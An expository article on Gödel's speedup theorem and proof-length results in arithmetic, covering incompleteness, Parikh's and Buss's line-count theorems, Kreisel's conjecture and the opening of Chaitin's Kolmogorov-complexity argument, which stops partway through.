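# Gödel's speedup theorem and true statements without short proofs

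## Formal theories, proofs and how a proof's length is measured

The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel announced his speedup theorem in 1936. According to the theorem, some theorems that a system of axioms already proves have shorter proofs in a stronger system, and the reduction in length can exceed what any computable function predicts. His better-known incompleteness theorems of 1931 imply that any consistent system of axioms with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers without a proof.

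A search for a proof can fail for different reasons. The four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ, has a proof, but every known proof is long and relies on a computer to check hundreds of cases. The statement that the usual axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction is true, as nearly all mathematicians believe, but it has no proof of any length from those axioms. The statement that every odd number above 1 is prime is false, since 9 is not prime. Someone who has searched for a proof for a year without finding one cannot tell from that alone which of these reasons applies.

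Logicians usually cannot determine whether a theorem has a short proof that everyone has missed. For example, nobody knows whether the four colour theorem has one. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, called it a very distant goal to show that such a theorem has no short proof in a reasonable theory. The lower bounds on proof length that logicians can establish are for artificial statements, or for natural statements in very weak systems.

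### Theories and formal proofs

A formal theory consists of a formal language, a set of axioms in that language and some rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, the set of axioms may be infinite, but a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a given formula is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A formal proof is then a finite list of formulas, each of which either is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The last formula on the list is the theorem. The most common rule is modus ponens: from P and P → Q, infer Q. Here is a complete formal proof that 1 + 0 = 1:

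1. ∀x (x + 0 = x), an axiom of arithmetic
2. ∀x (x + 0 = x) → 1 + 0 = 1, a logical axiom of the form "if all x have the property, then 1 has it"
3. 1 + 0 = 1, from lines 1 and 2 by modus ponens

Logicians write that a theory T proves A when a T-proof of A exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

A program can check such a list mechanically. It compares line 1 with the axioms, compares line 2 with a fixed pattern, and confirms that line 2 consists of line 1, an arrow and line 3. If every line is labeled with the rule and the earlier lines it uses, the checking time grows roughly in proportion to the number of symbols in the proof. Lean and other proof assistants, the programs in which mathematicians write fully formal proofs, do this kind of checking. Pudlak's general definition requires only that the checking time stay below some fixed power of the proof's size, and he treats this as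 the one property that every formalization of proof must have.

A program can search for a proof by listing all strings of symbols in order of length and checking each one, and it will eventually find a proof if one exists. The search is slow, because an alphabet of 50 symbols already gives about 10^170 strings of length 100. The program also cannot compute a length at which it could safely give up. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem of T with n symbols had a T-proof of at most f(n) symbols. Then a program could decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by computing f(n), checking every string up to that length, and answering "no" if none of them is a proof. But Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others showed in the 1930s that no program can decide this for a consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic. So for any computable function f, some theorem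 with n symbols has a shortest proof of more than f(n) symbols.

This argument does not apply to some weak theories. A program can decide every sentence of Presburger arithmetic, for example, which is the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication. Pakhomov and Daoud (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, show that under one choice of its axioms, every true sentence has a proof whose length is at most triply exponential in the length of the sentence, which is a very large but computable bound.

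Searching for a proof of at most a fixed length is a finite problem, so the only question is how long the search takes. Gödel raised this question in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. He asked how fast the best possible machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols, and he thought it quite possible that the time grows only like n or n². Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, points out that the existence of such a machine would imply that P = NP, i.e. that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Buss argues against this possibility on the premise that discovering mathematical truths is inherently hard for people and machines alike, but nobody has proved that P ≠ NP.

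### A ladder of theories

The standard theory of the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic (PA). It has axioms for zero, the step from x to x + 1, addition and multiplication, along with induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. Induction is an axiom scheme, with one axiom for each formula that expresses a property. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but one can check mechanically whether a given formula is an axiom.

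The variables of PA range over numbers only. Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers, and axioms stating that, for every formula Φ(n), there is a set of exactly those n that satisfy it. Simpson's *The Gödel Hierarchy and Reverse Mathematics* (2009) credits the logicians David Hilbert and Paul Bernays with discovering that the vast majority of core mathematics, including analysis, algebra and geometry, can be carried out in second-order arithmetic. Third-order arithmetic adds sets of sets of numbers, and so on. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory (named after Ernst Zermelo and Abraham Fraenkel, with a C for the axiom of choice), deals with sets of every kind and is more than enough for ordinary mathematics. The lower theories correspond in strength to truncated versions of ZFC. PA corresponds to ZFC without the axiom that an infinite set exists, and second-order arithmetic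 corresponds to ZFC without the axiom that the subsets of a set themselves form a set.

Con(T) is the arithmetical sentence expressing that no T-proof ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Gödel's method of coding proofs as numbers lets us write this sentence. Simpson ranks T₂ above T₁ in strength when T₂ proves Con(T₁). Second-order arithmetic is stronger than PA in this sense because it can define the set of all true sentences of first-order arithmetic, which PA cannot do. It can then prove that this set contains every axiom of PA and is closed under the rules of inference. By induction on the number of lines in a proof, every theorem of PA is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, no PA-proof ends in it. The same argument works at each further order, and ZFC proves the consistency of all these theories. Adding axioms that assert the existence of extremely large infinite sets gives theories stronger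 than ZFC.

Such a consistency proof gives limited reassurance, because anyone who doubts PA has at least as much reason to doubt second-order arithmetic. Simpson accordingly reads "T₂ is higher" as "T₂ is less surely consistent", among other things. A higher theory proves more theorems but also assumes more.

It is also a little surprising that theories form a ladder at all. One can construct artificial pairs of theories in which neither proves the other's consistency, but the theories that mathematicians have found worth studying almost always fall into a single order. Friedman, Rathjen and Weiermann recall in *Slow Consistency* that this fact has been called one of the great mysteries of the foundation of mathematics.

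### Gödel's two incompleteness theorems

The first incompleteness theorem, in J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 form, states that any consistent formal theory F that includes a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language contains a sentence that F neither proves nor refutes.

The proof begins by coding formulas as numbers. Each symbol gets a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The string 0 = 0 then becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1, which can be stored as the exponents of successive primes in the single number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it also gets a number. Because checking proofs is mechanical, "x is the code of an F-proof of the formula with code y" is an arithmetical relation between numbers, and F can verify each particular case by calculation.

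Gödel next needs a sentence that is true exactly when F does not prove it. Let B(x) be a formula expressing that F has no proof of the sentence obtained by replacing the variable in the formula with code x by the number x. Let b be the code of B, and let G be the sentence B(b). Then G expresses that F has no proof of the sentence obtained by putting b into the formula with code b. That formula is B, so the resulting sentence is G itself. Hence G is true if and only if F has no proof of G, and F itself proves this equivalence.

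Suppose F proved G. The proof would have a code number, and F could prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of G. By the equivalence, F would then also prove "not G" and be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, so G is true, because G is true exactly when F does not prove it. Showing that F does not refute G requires an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, which Rosser removed by using a more elaborate sentence.

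G is a Π1 sentence, a claim that every natural number passes a certain mechanical test, so a single counterexample would refute it. For G, the test is that the number does not code an F-proof of G. Con(F) has the same form.

For the second theorem, Gödel observed that the argument just given is about finite strings, and hence about numbers. F has enough arithmetic to carry it out, so F proves "if Con(F), then G". If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G by modus ponens, but a consistent F does not prove G. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. The full proof requires, among other things, showing inside F that whatever F proves, F also proves to be provable. The theorem also depends on how consistency is expressed, since F does prove its own "consistency" if that is defined using Rosser's modified notion of proof.

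Provability is always relative to a theory, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the common summary that some truths cannot be proved. PA does not prove Con(PA), but second-order arithmetic does, and so, trivially, does PA with Con(PA) added as an axiom. The enlarged theory does not prove its own consistency sentence.

By the second theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent, so adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA gives another consistent theory. A program can check this theory's proofs flawlessly, but one of its theorems, the negation of Con(PA), is false. A correct check therefore shows that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true.

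### Size, lines and speedup

There are two common ways to measure the length of a formal proof. Its size is the number of symbols in it, and its number of lines is the number of formulas, whatever their length. A proof has at least as many symbols as lines, and it can have vastly more.

For example, let A₀ be the formula 0 = 0, and let each formula Aₖ₊₁ be (Aₖ ∧ Aₖ), where ∧ means "and". Getting from Aₖ to Aₖ₊₁ takes three lines: the logical axiom Aₖ → (Aₖ → (Aₖ ∧ Aₖ)) and two uses of modus ponens. A₃₀ therefore has a proof of only 91 lines. But each formula is more than twice as long as the one before, and the last line alone has about 6.4 billion symbols.

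In that example the theorem itself is enormous. Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* describes a trick, due to the logician William Craig, that hides a proof's length even when the theorem is short. The trick replaces the axioms of PA with a new axiom "A and k = k" for every theorem A of PA and every number k that codes a PA-proof of A, with k written out as a 0 preceded by k successor symbols. A program can recognise these axioms by decoding k and checking the proof. The new system has the same theorems as PA, and each follows from an axiom in a fixed number of lines, but that axiom contains a huge numeral that encodes the entire original proof. Counting lines is informative only for theories with a finite list of axiom schemes and rules, which excludes systems like this one.

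Size is the more robust measure because the usual styles of formal proof are polynomially equivalent, so a proof in one converts into a proof in another whose size is at most some fixed power of the original's. A style that forbids lemmas is an exception. The choice of axioms still affects proof size, even between two sets of axioms with the same theorems. Pakhomov and Daoud compare two such sets for Presburger arithmetic, one with the full induction scheme and one that instead has a separate axiom for each prime p, listing the p possible remainders on division by p. For each n they write a fairly short sentence stating that division with remainder works for every divisor up to 2^(2^n). The sentence can be short because it defines multiplication by large numbers in terms of multiplication by smaller ones, squaring the range at each stage.

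With induction, the length of this sentence's proof grows only like a power of n. Without induction, every proof must include an axiom for some very large prime, because Pakhomov and Daoud construct, for each prime p, a number system in which the axioms for all smaller primes hold but division by p fails. At n = 5, every such proof contains an axiom with more than 2^31 symbols, about two billion.

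A theory S has speedup f over a theory T if, for some sentences that both prove, the shortest T-proof is longer than f(n), where n is the length of the shortest S-proof. Length can mean either size or number of lines, so a claim of speedup must specify which. The speedup is noncomputable if this condition holds for every computable function f. The definition covers only sentences that T can prove. S may also prove sentences that T cannot, such as Con(T), but that is a separate benefit of the stronger theory.

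Many results about proof length use the tower function as a yardstick, which grows faster than the double exponential of the Presburger example. It starts at 2, and each later value is 2 raised to the power of the previous one: 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and then 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 decimal digits. The double exponential 2^(2^n) also equals 65,536 at n = 4, but at n = 5 it is only about 4.3 billion. The tower function eventually overtakes every exponential tower of fixed height, and logicians call such growth nonelementary. A program of a few lines can compute the tower function, so a noncomputable speedup exceeds it as well.

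## Gödel's 1936 theorem: a stronger theory can shorten proofs beyond any computable bound

A small change to Gödel's sentence G gives a theorem that has only enormous proofs in a theory T but a short proof in a slightly stronger theory. The new sentence expresses that it has no T-proof below a certain length, whereas G expresses that it has no T-proof of any length. In the first two examples, T is any consistent theory that includes PA.

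### A theorem whose proofs all exceed a googolplex of symbols

A googolplex is 10^(10^100), or 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Nobody could write out its digits, because the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But the expression 10^(10^100) is short, and PA can define exponentiation in terms of addition and multiplication, so a short sentence of arithmetic can mention a googolplex. Let n be a googolplex. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence G_n that expresses the following:

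"This sentence has no T-proof of at most n symbols."

Suppose G_n had a T-proof of at most n symbols. Then T could prove by calculation that this string is a proof of G_n with at most n symbols. T would therefore also prove "not G_n" and be inconsistent. Since T is consistent, no such proof exists. This is exactly what G_n states, so G_n is true.

Unlike G, the sentence G_n has a proof in T. Only finitely many strings have at most n symbols, and T can prove by calculation that each of them is not a proof of G_n. Together these calculations prove G_n. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, this proof has to check more than 50^n strings. Theories such as PA and ZFC have shorter proofs, since Pudlak's bounds for the related sentences Con_T(n) imply that G_n has a proof whose length is at most a fixed power of n. But every T-proof of G_n has more than n symbols, so when n is very large, no one can write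 one down.

The argument that G_n is true used only the consistency of T. Because the argument is about finite strings and works the same way for every n, T proves that if Con(T) holds, then every G_n holds. If we add Con(T) to T as an axiom, each G_n follows by substituting the definition of n into this general result. The proof is longer than the general argument by little more than the length of that definition, which for a googolplex is a few symbols.

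Accepting the new axiom requires little extra trust in this case. An inconsistent T would prove everything, so a reader who took the astronomically long T-proof as showing that G_n is true would already be relying on the consistency of T. Consistency is also enough for Π1 sentences such as G_n, because if a Π1 theorem of T were false, a calculation in T would prove a counterexample, and T would be inconsistent.

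T has a short proof that a T-proof of G_n exists. Either G_n has a T-proof of at most n symbols, or it has none and the exhaustive check gives a longer one, and T can carry out this argument briefly. But T has no short proof that "T proves G_n" implies G_n, since otherwise G_n would have a short T-proof too. Buss reports that Rohit Parikh described theorems of this kind for PA in 1971. For any primitive recursive function (roughly, one that a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed in advance), Parikh could make the gap between the lengths of the two proofs at least as large as that function. Pudlak extends this to any function that T can prove to have a value for every input.

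### From a googolplex to any computable function

The same construction works when a program supplies the bound. Let f be a computable function that never decreases, and consider, for each number k, the sentence

"If the program for f outputs y on input k, then this sentence has no T-proof of at most y symbols."

Call this sentence G_f(k). By the earlier argument, it is true and every T-proof of it has more than f(k) symbols. One T-proof traces the program on input k to compute f(k), then verifies that no string of at most f(k) symbols is a proof of G_f(k). T does not have to prove that the program halts on every input, because this proof uses only the run on input k.

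In T plus Con(T), one general proof again covers all k. Substituting a particular k takes roughly log k digits, so G_f(k) has a proof of at most a + b log k symbols, where a and b depend on f but not on k. For every sufficiently large k, this is less than k, while every T-proof of G_f(k) has more than f(k) symbols. Since f can be any computable function, T plus Con(T) has noncomputable speedup over T.

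The sentences depend on f. To get a gap larger than the tower function, one writes a program for the tower function into the sentence, and a program for a faster-growing function gives a larger gap. All of these sentences are artificial, and no mathematician would have asked about them for their own sake.

### Almost any new axiom will do

Axioms other than Con(T) can also shorten proofs this much. More generally, Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971) proved in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms* that, for a theory T and a sentence A, if no program can decide which sentences T plus not-A proves, then T plus A has noncomputable speedup over T. Proof length here is counted in symbols.

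The proof depends on sentences of the form "A or B". For every sentence B, the theory T plus not-A proves B exactly when T proves "A or B". If T plus not-A proves B, then T proves "if not-A, then B", which is logically equivalent to "A or B". Conversely, "A or B" and not-A together imply B.

In T plus A, however, "A or B" always has a proof of three lines, whatever B is:

1. A, the new axiom
2. A → (A ∨ B), a logical axiom
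3. A ∨ B, from lines 1 and 2 by modus ponens

If A has a symbols and B has b symbols, these three lines have 4a + 2b + 5 symbols, counting the connectives and the brackets.

Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem of T whose shortest proof in T plus A has m symbols has a T-proof of at most f(m) symbols. We can assume that f never decreases, since otherwise we can replace f(m) by the largest of f(0), f(1), ..., f(m). So whenever T proves "A or B", that sentence has a T-proof of at most f(4a + 2b + 5) symbols. A program could then decide whether T plus not-A proves B by computing this bound and checking whether any string up to that length is a T-proof of "A or B". But by assumption no program can decide this, so no such f exists.

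The condition on T plus not-A is easy to satisfy. Robinson arithmetic is a weak theory with finitely many axioms for successor, addition and multiplication and no induction scheme. No consistent theory that includes it is decidable. If T includes Robinson arithmetic and does not prove A, then T plus not-A is consistent and therefore undecidable. So, as Pudlak notes, any proper extension of T has noncomputable speedup over T.

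An extension does not have to be true to shorten proofs. Assume that every theorem of PA is true. Then PA is consistent, so the negation of Con(PA) is false and PA does not prove it. By the theorem, adding this false axiom to PA shortens some proofs of PA's own theorems beyond any computable bound. An inconsistent extension even proves every sentence in a few lines. So shortening proofs is not evidence that an axiom is true. The PA theorems that get shorter proofs are still as trustworthy as PA, but a reader who sees only the short proof cannot tell from it whether PA proves the same sentence.

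In these examples, the proof is shorter in T plus A because "A or B" follows at once from the axiom A, whatever B is. Without the axiom, a proof in T has to derive B from not-A, which can be arbitrarily hard. The speedup theorem therefore does not imply that adding axioms makes an interesting result such as the four colour theorem easier to prove.

Still, it complicates explaining why a problem is hard by showing that it has no short proof. Pudlak imagines someone proving that P ≠ NP has no feasible proof in set theory. Adding an intuitively correct axiom, such as the consistency of set theory, might make a short proof possible, and the lower bound would not explain why nobody can settle the question. He concludes that it is more reasonable to study weak theories as well and find out which theories are adequate for which problems.

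Royer (1989), in *Two recursion theoretic characterizations of proof speed-ups*, found an exact condition for noncomputable speedup in symbols. Let S be a theory that extends T, and call a sentence new if S proves it and T does not. In the simplest case, Royer's condition is that no program can list all the new sentences without also listing some theorem of T. We can see why by looking at both directions:

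- If a computable f did bound the lengths of T-proofs, a program could list exactly the new sentences. It would go through all S-proofs, and for each one of m symbols it would check all strings of up to f(m) symbols for a T-proof of the same sentence. If there was none, it would list the sentence.
- If some program does list all the new sentences and no theorems of T, then we can compute a bound. For each of the finitely many sentences that have an S-proof of at most m symbols, we wait until either the program lists the sentence or a search finds a T-proof of it. One of these must happen. The length of the longest T-proof found in this way is a bound for m.

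### What Gödel announced

Zᵢ denotes i-th-order arithmetic, so Z₁ is PA and Z₂ is second-order arithmetic. In a two-page note published in 1936, Gödel stated without proof that Zᵢ₊₁ has noncomputable speedup over Zᵢ for every i. He measured the length of a proof by its number of lines.

If we count symbols instead, the claim follows from earlier results. Zᵢ₊₁ can define truth for the sentences of Zᵢ and so proves Con(Zᵢ), which Zᵢ does not. The sentences G_f(k) and the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem therefore each give a noncomputable speedup. In his 2021 lecture, Buss credits the proof of this version to Andrzej Mostowski's 1952 book and to Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski.

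The proofs do not work when length is measured in lines, because a line can be arbitrarily long. Infinitely many proofs have at most n lines, whereas only finitely many strings have at most n symbols. There are infinitely many one-line proofs, for example, since any formulas may replace P and Q in the axiom scheme P → (Q → P). So a theory cannot establish "this sentence has no proof of at most n lines" by checking every candidate. The Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski argument fails for the same reason, because the program would have to search through infinitely many proofs and might never answer "no".

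This difficulty can be avoided for a theory with finitely many axioms. Pudlak's chapter gives a theorem about first-order logic that he proved with Jan Krajíček. If a sentence has a proof of n lines, then it also has a proof whose number of symbols is at most a computable function of n and the sentence. This second proof may have more lines than the first. In such theories, a computable bound on lines would therefore give a computable bound on symbols, which the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem rules out. But no finite list of axioms is equivalent to PA, because of its induction scheme, and the same problem arises for the higher orders.

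Counting lines instead of symbols also allows a stronger kind of speedup. Only finitely many sentences have an S-proof of at most k symbols, so the shortest T-proofs of those that T also proves have a maximum length, even if no program can compute it. But infinitely many sentences can have an S-proof of at most k lines, and their shortest T-proofs may have no common bound. In that case S has unbounded speedup over T, meaning that no function of the number of lines, computable or not, limits the length of the T-proofs.

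### Parikh's theorem about proofs with few lines

Parikh (1973), in *Some results on the length of proofs*, gave the first proof of a case of Gödel's claim for proof length counted in lines, 37 years after Gödel announced it. The proof is for PA*, a version of PA that has addition and multiplication as relations instead of functions. Its formulas can state that z is the sum of x and y, but "x + y" is not an expression for a number. The only expressions for numbers in PA* are 0 or a variable with any number of successor symbols S in front, such as SSS0 for 3 or SSx for x + 2.

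Parikh's main theorem concerns the instances A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on of a formula A(x), with each number written as 0 preceded by successor symbols. If, for some fixed k, PA* proves every instance in at most k lines, then PA* also proves "for all x, A(x)". The converse holds because each instance follows from the general statement in a constant number of lines.

There are infinitely many proofs of at most k lines, so Parikh looked at their skeletons. A skeleton shows which rule or axiom scheme produces each line and which earlier lines it uses, but leaves out the formulas. For example, it might show that line 5 comes from lines 2 and 4 by modus ponens. PA* has finitely many schemes and rules, so there are only finitely many skeletons with at most k lines.

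The next step is to determine when a given skeleton can be filled in with formulas to make a proof of A(n). If line 5 comes from lines 2 and 4 by modus ponens, then either line 4 has to be the formula "line 2 → line 5" or line 2 has to be "line 4 → line 5". Each step in the skeleton gives an equation of this sort between unknown formulas. Computer scientists call solving such equations unification, and a standard method determines where the connectives, quantifiers and relation symbols go in all the formulas.

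This leaves the expressions for numbers. In the restricted language of PA*, the only unknowns in such an expression are the symbol at its end and the number of successor symbols. For example, substituting SS0 for x in SSSx gives SSSSS0, which corresponds to the equation 3 + 2 = 5. All the remaining conditions reduce to equations in which two unknown numbers are equal, one is the sum of two others, or one differs from another by a constant. Presburger arithmetic can express all of these because it has addition. So for each k there is a formula of Presburger arithmetic that is true of exactly those n for which A(n) has a PA*-proof of at most k lines.

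The theorem then follows in three steps:

1. Suppose that every instance A(n) has a PA*-proof of at most k lines. Then the Presburger formula is true of every number. Presburger arithmetic proves every true sentence in its language, so it proves this one, and PA* does as well.
2. PA* therefore proves that every A(n) has a PA*-proof of at most k lines. The solution to the first part of the unification problem also limits how complex the formulas in these proofs have to be.
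3. PA* can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity, and it can prove that proofs containing only such formulas have true conclusions. So PA* proves that every A(n) is true.

The argument also shows that a program can decide whether a given sentence has a PA*-proof of at most k lines. Buss's survey of Parikh's work records the further consequence that, for each formula A(x) and each k, the numbers n for which A(n) has a PA*-proof of at most k lines consist of a finite set and finitely many arithmetic progressions. If A(x) is "x is prime", then for each k only finitely many primes have a PA*-proof of at most k lines that they are prime, because every infinite arithmetic progression of natural numbers contains numbers that are not prime.

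Parikh's theorem and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem imply that second-order arithmetic has unbounded speedup over PA*. PA* proves each bounded sentence Con_PA*(n) by a finite search. Second-order arithmetic proves Con(PA*) once and then derives each bounded sentence in a fixed number of additional lines. If PA* could prove every bounded sentence in at most k lines, for some fixed k, then by Parikh's theorem it would prove Con(PA*), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

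Parikh's method works only in the restricted language. When + and × are function symbols, expressions can branch, as in (x + y) × (z + 1), and equations between unknown expressions no longer reduce to sums of whole numbers. According to Buss's survey, Warren Goldfarb proved in 1981 that no program can solve the corresponding unification problem in general. Vladimir Orevkov, and independently Krajíček and Pudlák, later showed that no program can decide whether a given skeleton fits a proof of a given formula.

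### Kreisel's conjecture

Georg Kreisel conjectured that Parikh's theorem holds for PA itself: if there is a fixed k such that PA proves every instance A(n) in at most k lines, then PA proves "for all x, A(x)". The numeral for a large n contains n successor symbols, and a proof with few lines seems unable to use all of them, so it ought to work the same way for other large numbers.

This idea leads to a proof for theories with finitely many axioms, a case Tohru Miyatake first proved in 1980. Pudlak sketches a different argument. Given a proof of A(n) with at most k lines, one first removes its lemmas, which lengthens it by an amount that depends only on k and A. One then treats the numeral for n as an unknown expression and looks for the most general proof with the same skeleton. Each expression in that proof has at most L symbols, where L also depends only on k and A. If n is larger than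 L, the numeral is too long to appear in it, so the most general proof contains m successor symbols followed by a variable y, for some m at most L. It therefore proves A(m + y) for every y. The only cases left are the numbers below m, and by assumption each of these has its own proof.

The second half of this argument fails for PA because the conditions on the expressions in the proof no longer form the right kind of unification problem. Matthias Baaz and Pudlak proved the conjecture in 1993 for a fragment of PA with a limited form of induction. The question still seems to be open for PA. Buss mentions the conjecture only as a hypothesis in his 2021 lecture, and Cavagnetto calls it an open problem in *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*. Pudlak adds that the answer may depend on how one formalizes PA, even between versions with the same theorems.

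Baaz pointed out that the conjecture would give a speedup in the number of lines. Suppose it holds for a theory T, and T proves every instance of some A(x), such as Con_T(x), but not the general statement. If we add "for all x, A(x)" as an axiom, every instance follows in a constant number of lines. If T alone could prove every instance within some fixed number of lines, then by the conjecture it would also prove the general statement, which it does not. So adding the axiom gives unbounded speedup. This is Parikh's argument with the conjecture in place of his theorem.

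### Buss's proof for the usual language

Krajíček (1989), in *On the Number of Steps in Proofs*, showed that proofs can partly avoid long formulas in schematic systems, which have a finite list of axiom schemes and rules and may have variables of higher orders. Let the depth of a formula be the greatest number of nested connectives and quantifiers in it. Krajíček proved that if a formula B has a proof of k lines, it also has one of k lines in which every formula has depth at most c·k plus the depth of B, where c depends only on the system. A rule such as modus ponens depends only on the outer structure of the formulas and on whether certain parts are identical. One can therefore replace the parts that lie too deep to matter with a trivial formula such as y = y, as long as one replaces identical parts in the same way.

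This result limits the logical structure of the formulas but not the length of the expressions for numbers. Accounts differ on who first extended Parikh's speedup to all orders. Burel (2011), in *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo*, credits Krajíček's paper, while Buss's survey credits a note that Parikh wrote for the 1986 edition of Gödel's collected works. Both proofs covered only languages without + and × as function symbols.

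Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave what he described as the first publicly known proof of Gödel's claim for the usual language, in which + and × are function symbols. For each i, there are infinitely many Π1 sentences φ₁, φ₂, ... that Zᵢ proves, and a fixed k such that Zᵢ₊₁ proves each of them in at most k lines. No fixed number of lines is enough to prove each of them in Zᵢ. This remains true if every propositional tautology counts as an axiom, so the proofs in Zᵢ are not long merely because of propositional reasoning.

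Buss could not use consistency statements as Parikh did, because without Kreisel's conjecture nobody knows whether proofs of these statements need more and more lines. He lists as an open problem finding lower bounds on the number of lines a theory needs to prove that it has no proof of a contradiction in at most n lines. His first proof instead returns to self-reference, using a sentence φⱼ which expresses that φⱼ has no Zᵢ-proof of at most j lines.

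If Zᵢ proved φⱼ in at most j lines, a calculation in Zᵢ could verify that proof, so Zᵢ would also prove "not φⱼ". Since Zᵢ is consistent, any proof of φⱼ in Zᵢ needs more than j lines, and no fixed number of lines is enough for all the sentences φⱼ. The verification might take a huge number of lines, because the proof might contain huge expressions. Any contradiction is enough for this argument, however long its derivation, but passing from φⱼ to a bounded consistency statement would require a short derivation of the contradiction.

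We still need to show that Zᵢ proves φⱼ, since a proof in Zᵢ cannot check infinitely many proofs one by one. Krajíček's depth bound suggests an argument that works inside Zᵢ. Suppose that φⱼ has a proof of at most j lines. Then it also has one in which all the formulas have limited depth. Zᵢ can define truth for formulas up to any fixed depth, and can prove that such a proof has a true conclusion. So φⱼ is true, and therefore has no proof of at most j lines, which is a contradiction. Zᵢ therefore proves φⱼ. The truth definition grows with j, and so does the proof of φⱼ.

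Zᵢ₊₁ can define truth for all sentences of Zᵢ at once, so a single proof in Zᵢ₊₁ can show that every φⱼ is true, and the individual sentences follow from it. Buss used the theorem of Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich to write each φⱼ as a Π1 sentence and to keep all the proofs in Zᵢ₊₁ within the same number of lines. By this theorem, one can write down for any program a polynomial equation that has a solution in whole numbers exactly when the program halts.

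Buss also gave a second proof, which avoids self-reference and uses ideas from a 1981 paper by Richard Statman. Pudlak states the general result that Statman proved and Buss improved. Let T be a theory with a finite number of axiom schemes, and let A be a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes. Then T plus A has unbounded speedup over T when proofs are measured in lines. This result is the counterpart of the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem for lines, and like that theorem, it applies whether A is true or false.

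### How much of the saving in lines is computation

A proof in a higher-order theory may have fewer lines because the theory has stronger principles, or because its notation packs more routine work into each line. Burel examined this question using deduction modulo, a style of formal proof that separates reasoning from computation. It combines ordinary rules of inference with rewrite rules, which replace one expression or formula with another. Two formulas count as the same if the rewrite rules turn them into the same formula, and these computations do not count as lines. For example, a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 takes one line because the checker computes the sum.

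Rewrite rules can also replace formulas. One of Burel's examples turns x × y = 0 into "x = 0 or y = 0". Given a proof of t = 0, we can infer t × t = 0 in one more line, because the rule turns t × t = 0 into "t = 0 or t = 0".

Without restrictions, this would make line counts meaningless, since a rewrite system can carry out any computation and could hide an entire proof. Burel therefore requires that the final result of rewriting does not depend on the order of the steps, and that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the size of the formula. A program can then check the proofs in polynomial time. Even under these conditions, very simple rewrite systems give unbounded speedup in lines over the same theory with axioms in place of the rules.

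For each order of arithmetic, Burel constructed a rewrite system that satisfies these conditions and encodes the higher-order part. Any proof in higher-order arithmetic translates into a proof in first-order arithmetic with these rewrite rules, and the number of lines grows by at most a constant factor. First-order arithmetic with these rules thus has the same unbounded speedup over ordinary PA that Buss proved for the higher orders, so the set variables of second-order arithmetic are not essential to it. Burel concludes that simple computations account for the speedup, at least to some extent.

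Burel also expressed all of higher-order arithmetic as rewrite rules, with no axioms left over and no change in the length of proofs. But rewriting in this system does not always terminate, because of the rule for induction. He finds this unsurprising, since the strength of arithmetic lies in induction, and he recommends handling induction with a separate inference rule.

However, the rewrite rules carry assumptions of their own. Deduction modulo proves the same theorems as ordinary deduction with corresponding axioms, so first-order arithmetic with Burel's rules for the second order proves Con(PA), which PA does not. Someone who doubts the axioms of second-order arithmetic has the same reason to doubt these rules. The rules shorten the written proof by moving the stronger assumptions into the proof checker.

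## Chaitin's theorem: true statements about random strings that a theory cannot prove at any length

Each bounded Gödel sentence G_n has a T-proof, though it may be too long for anyone to write down. In 1971 Gregory Chaitin found a large family of true sentences that have no T-proof of any length. Each states that no short program prints a particular string of 0s and 1s.

### Kolmogorov complexity

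The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that, given no input, prints x and halts. A string of a million 1s has low complexity, because the 16-character (128-bit) Python program `print("1"*10**6)` prints it. Switching programming languages changes K(x) by at most a constant, since a program in the new language can begin with an interpreter for the old one.

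Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program prints at most one string. So the fraction of n-bit strings with K(x) < n − c is less than 2^(−c). For c = 20, this is less than one in a million. A million coin tosses therefore almost certainly give a string of complexity at least 999,980. For c = 0, the fraction is less than 1, so some n-bit string has no program shorter than n bits.

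One can prove that K(x) is at most L by running a program of L bits that prints x. Proving "K(x) > L" requires showing that no program of at most L bits prints x. Running the programs is enough to check the ones that halt, but some run forever, and running a program longer never proves that it will not halt. "K(x) > L" is a Π1 sentence, because it states that for every number t, no program of at most L bits prints x and halts within t steps.

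### Chaitin's proof

Let T be a consistent theory that includes PA. For each number L, consider a program that goes through T-proofs in order of length, looking for a proof of "K(x) > L" for some particular x. If it finds one, it prints that x and halts.

The program is the same for every L except for the number L, which takes about log₂ L bits to write. The program is therefore about c + log₂ L bits long, where c is the length of everything else, including the axioms of T and the proof checker.

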